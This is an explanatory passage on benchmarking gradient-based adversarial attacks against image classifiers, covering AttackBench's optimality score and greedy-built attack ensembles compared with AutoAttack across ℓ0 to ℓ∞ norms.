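Square Attack outperforming gradient attacks is informative only if the gradient attacks ran properly. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 gradient-based attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks using the AttackBench framework. AttackBench counts every forward and backward pass and records the smallest perturbation found during the run, whereas many software libraries return the result of the last step.

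AttackBench scores each attack's "optimality" by comparing its accuracy curve with the curve formed by the best result any attack achieved on each image. For example, four images might have best known distances of 0 (already misclassified), 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6. If no attack worked, accuracy would stay at 75% and the area under the curve up to 1.6 would be 1.2. The best distances reduce that area by 0.475, to 0.725. An attack that finds 1.2 instead of 0.9 for the third image reduces the area by only 0.4, so its optimality is 0.4/0.475, or 84%.

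Four methods consistently ranked near the top in AttackBench: APGD, DDN, PDPGD and σ-zero, an attack for the ℓ0 norm. But APGD performed poorly in one software library, so a researcher using that version might see a black-box attack outperform it and wrongly suspect gradient masking. Cinà and colleagues also found attacks that crashed under certain conditions. AttackBench covers only gradient-based attacks, so researchers can't use it to judge implementations of decision-based attacks.

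### Adversarial Frontiers

Later work has automated the choice of attacks as well as their settings. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a method that builds ensembles from AutoAttack's components, including Square Attack. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues went further by using the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation budget, rather than accuracy at a single budget, in the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

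The pool contains seven minimum-norm methods: FMN, DDN, ALMA, σ-zero, PDPGD, its close relative PDGD, and a new version of APGD that, like FMN, shrinks each image's perturbation budget after a success and expands it after a failure. Each run can use up to 1,000 forward and backward passes, and most methods can restart from random points. All seven can be used to target particular wrong classes.

A greedy algorithm divides a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes among attack runs. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds passes to whichever run raises the average optimality most per extra pass. In the ℓ∞ norm, the 4,000-pass ensemble uses 800 passes for FMN and the rest for APGD, mostly for restarts with the DLR loss. DDN was among the best individual attacks in AttackBench but appears in none of the final ensembles. An attack that is strong by itself can add little to an ensemble that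 already finds the same perturbations.

Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles using 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, from a total of 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet. The table gives averages over the 13 test models, with the 12,000-pass ensembles. The last column compares accuracies at the budget that AutoAttack normally uses:

| Norm | AutoAttack's optimality | New ensemble's optimality | Accuracy left by the new ensemble |
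|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 0.2 points higher |

The largest improvement was in the ℓ2 norm. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 20.3% and the new ensemble reduced it to 15.5%. In the ℓ∞ norm, which researchers have studied most, AutoAttack was still slightly better at the usual budget, leaving lower accuracy on eight of the 13 models. The comparison uses AutoAttack's combined result, so it does not show whether Square Attack contributed to that lead.

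At a single ℓ∞ budget, AutoAttack averaged between 192 and 6,691 passes per image, depending on how many images survived the early attacks. It therefore needed fewer passes than the 12,000-pass ensemble to produce a single accuracy figure. To draw a whole curve, however, Scionis and colleagues had to run AutoAttack at ten budgets, while the new ensembles produce the curve in one evaluation.

The pool contains no black-box attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't faithfully evaluate defences with obfuscated gradients or non-differentiable components. The optimality scores don't reveal this weakness because they compare each ensemble with the best results of the same white-box pool. An ensemble could therefore score 100% on a network where every gradient attack misses the nearest adversarial examples. None of the 30 models was trained on MNIST, the dataset where Square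 Attack had done best.

Scionis and colleagues note that the pool could include black-box attacks because it needs only a distance for each image. A decision-based attack such as HopSkipJumpAttack returns this distance directly, whereas Square Attack would need several runs at different budgets to find it. But on large images, HopSkipJumpAttack needs so many queries that it would rarely improve the pool's result unless the gradient attacks had failed badly.
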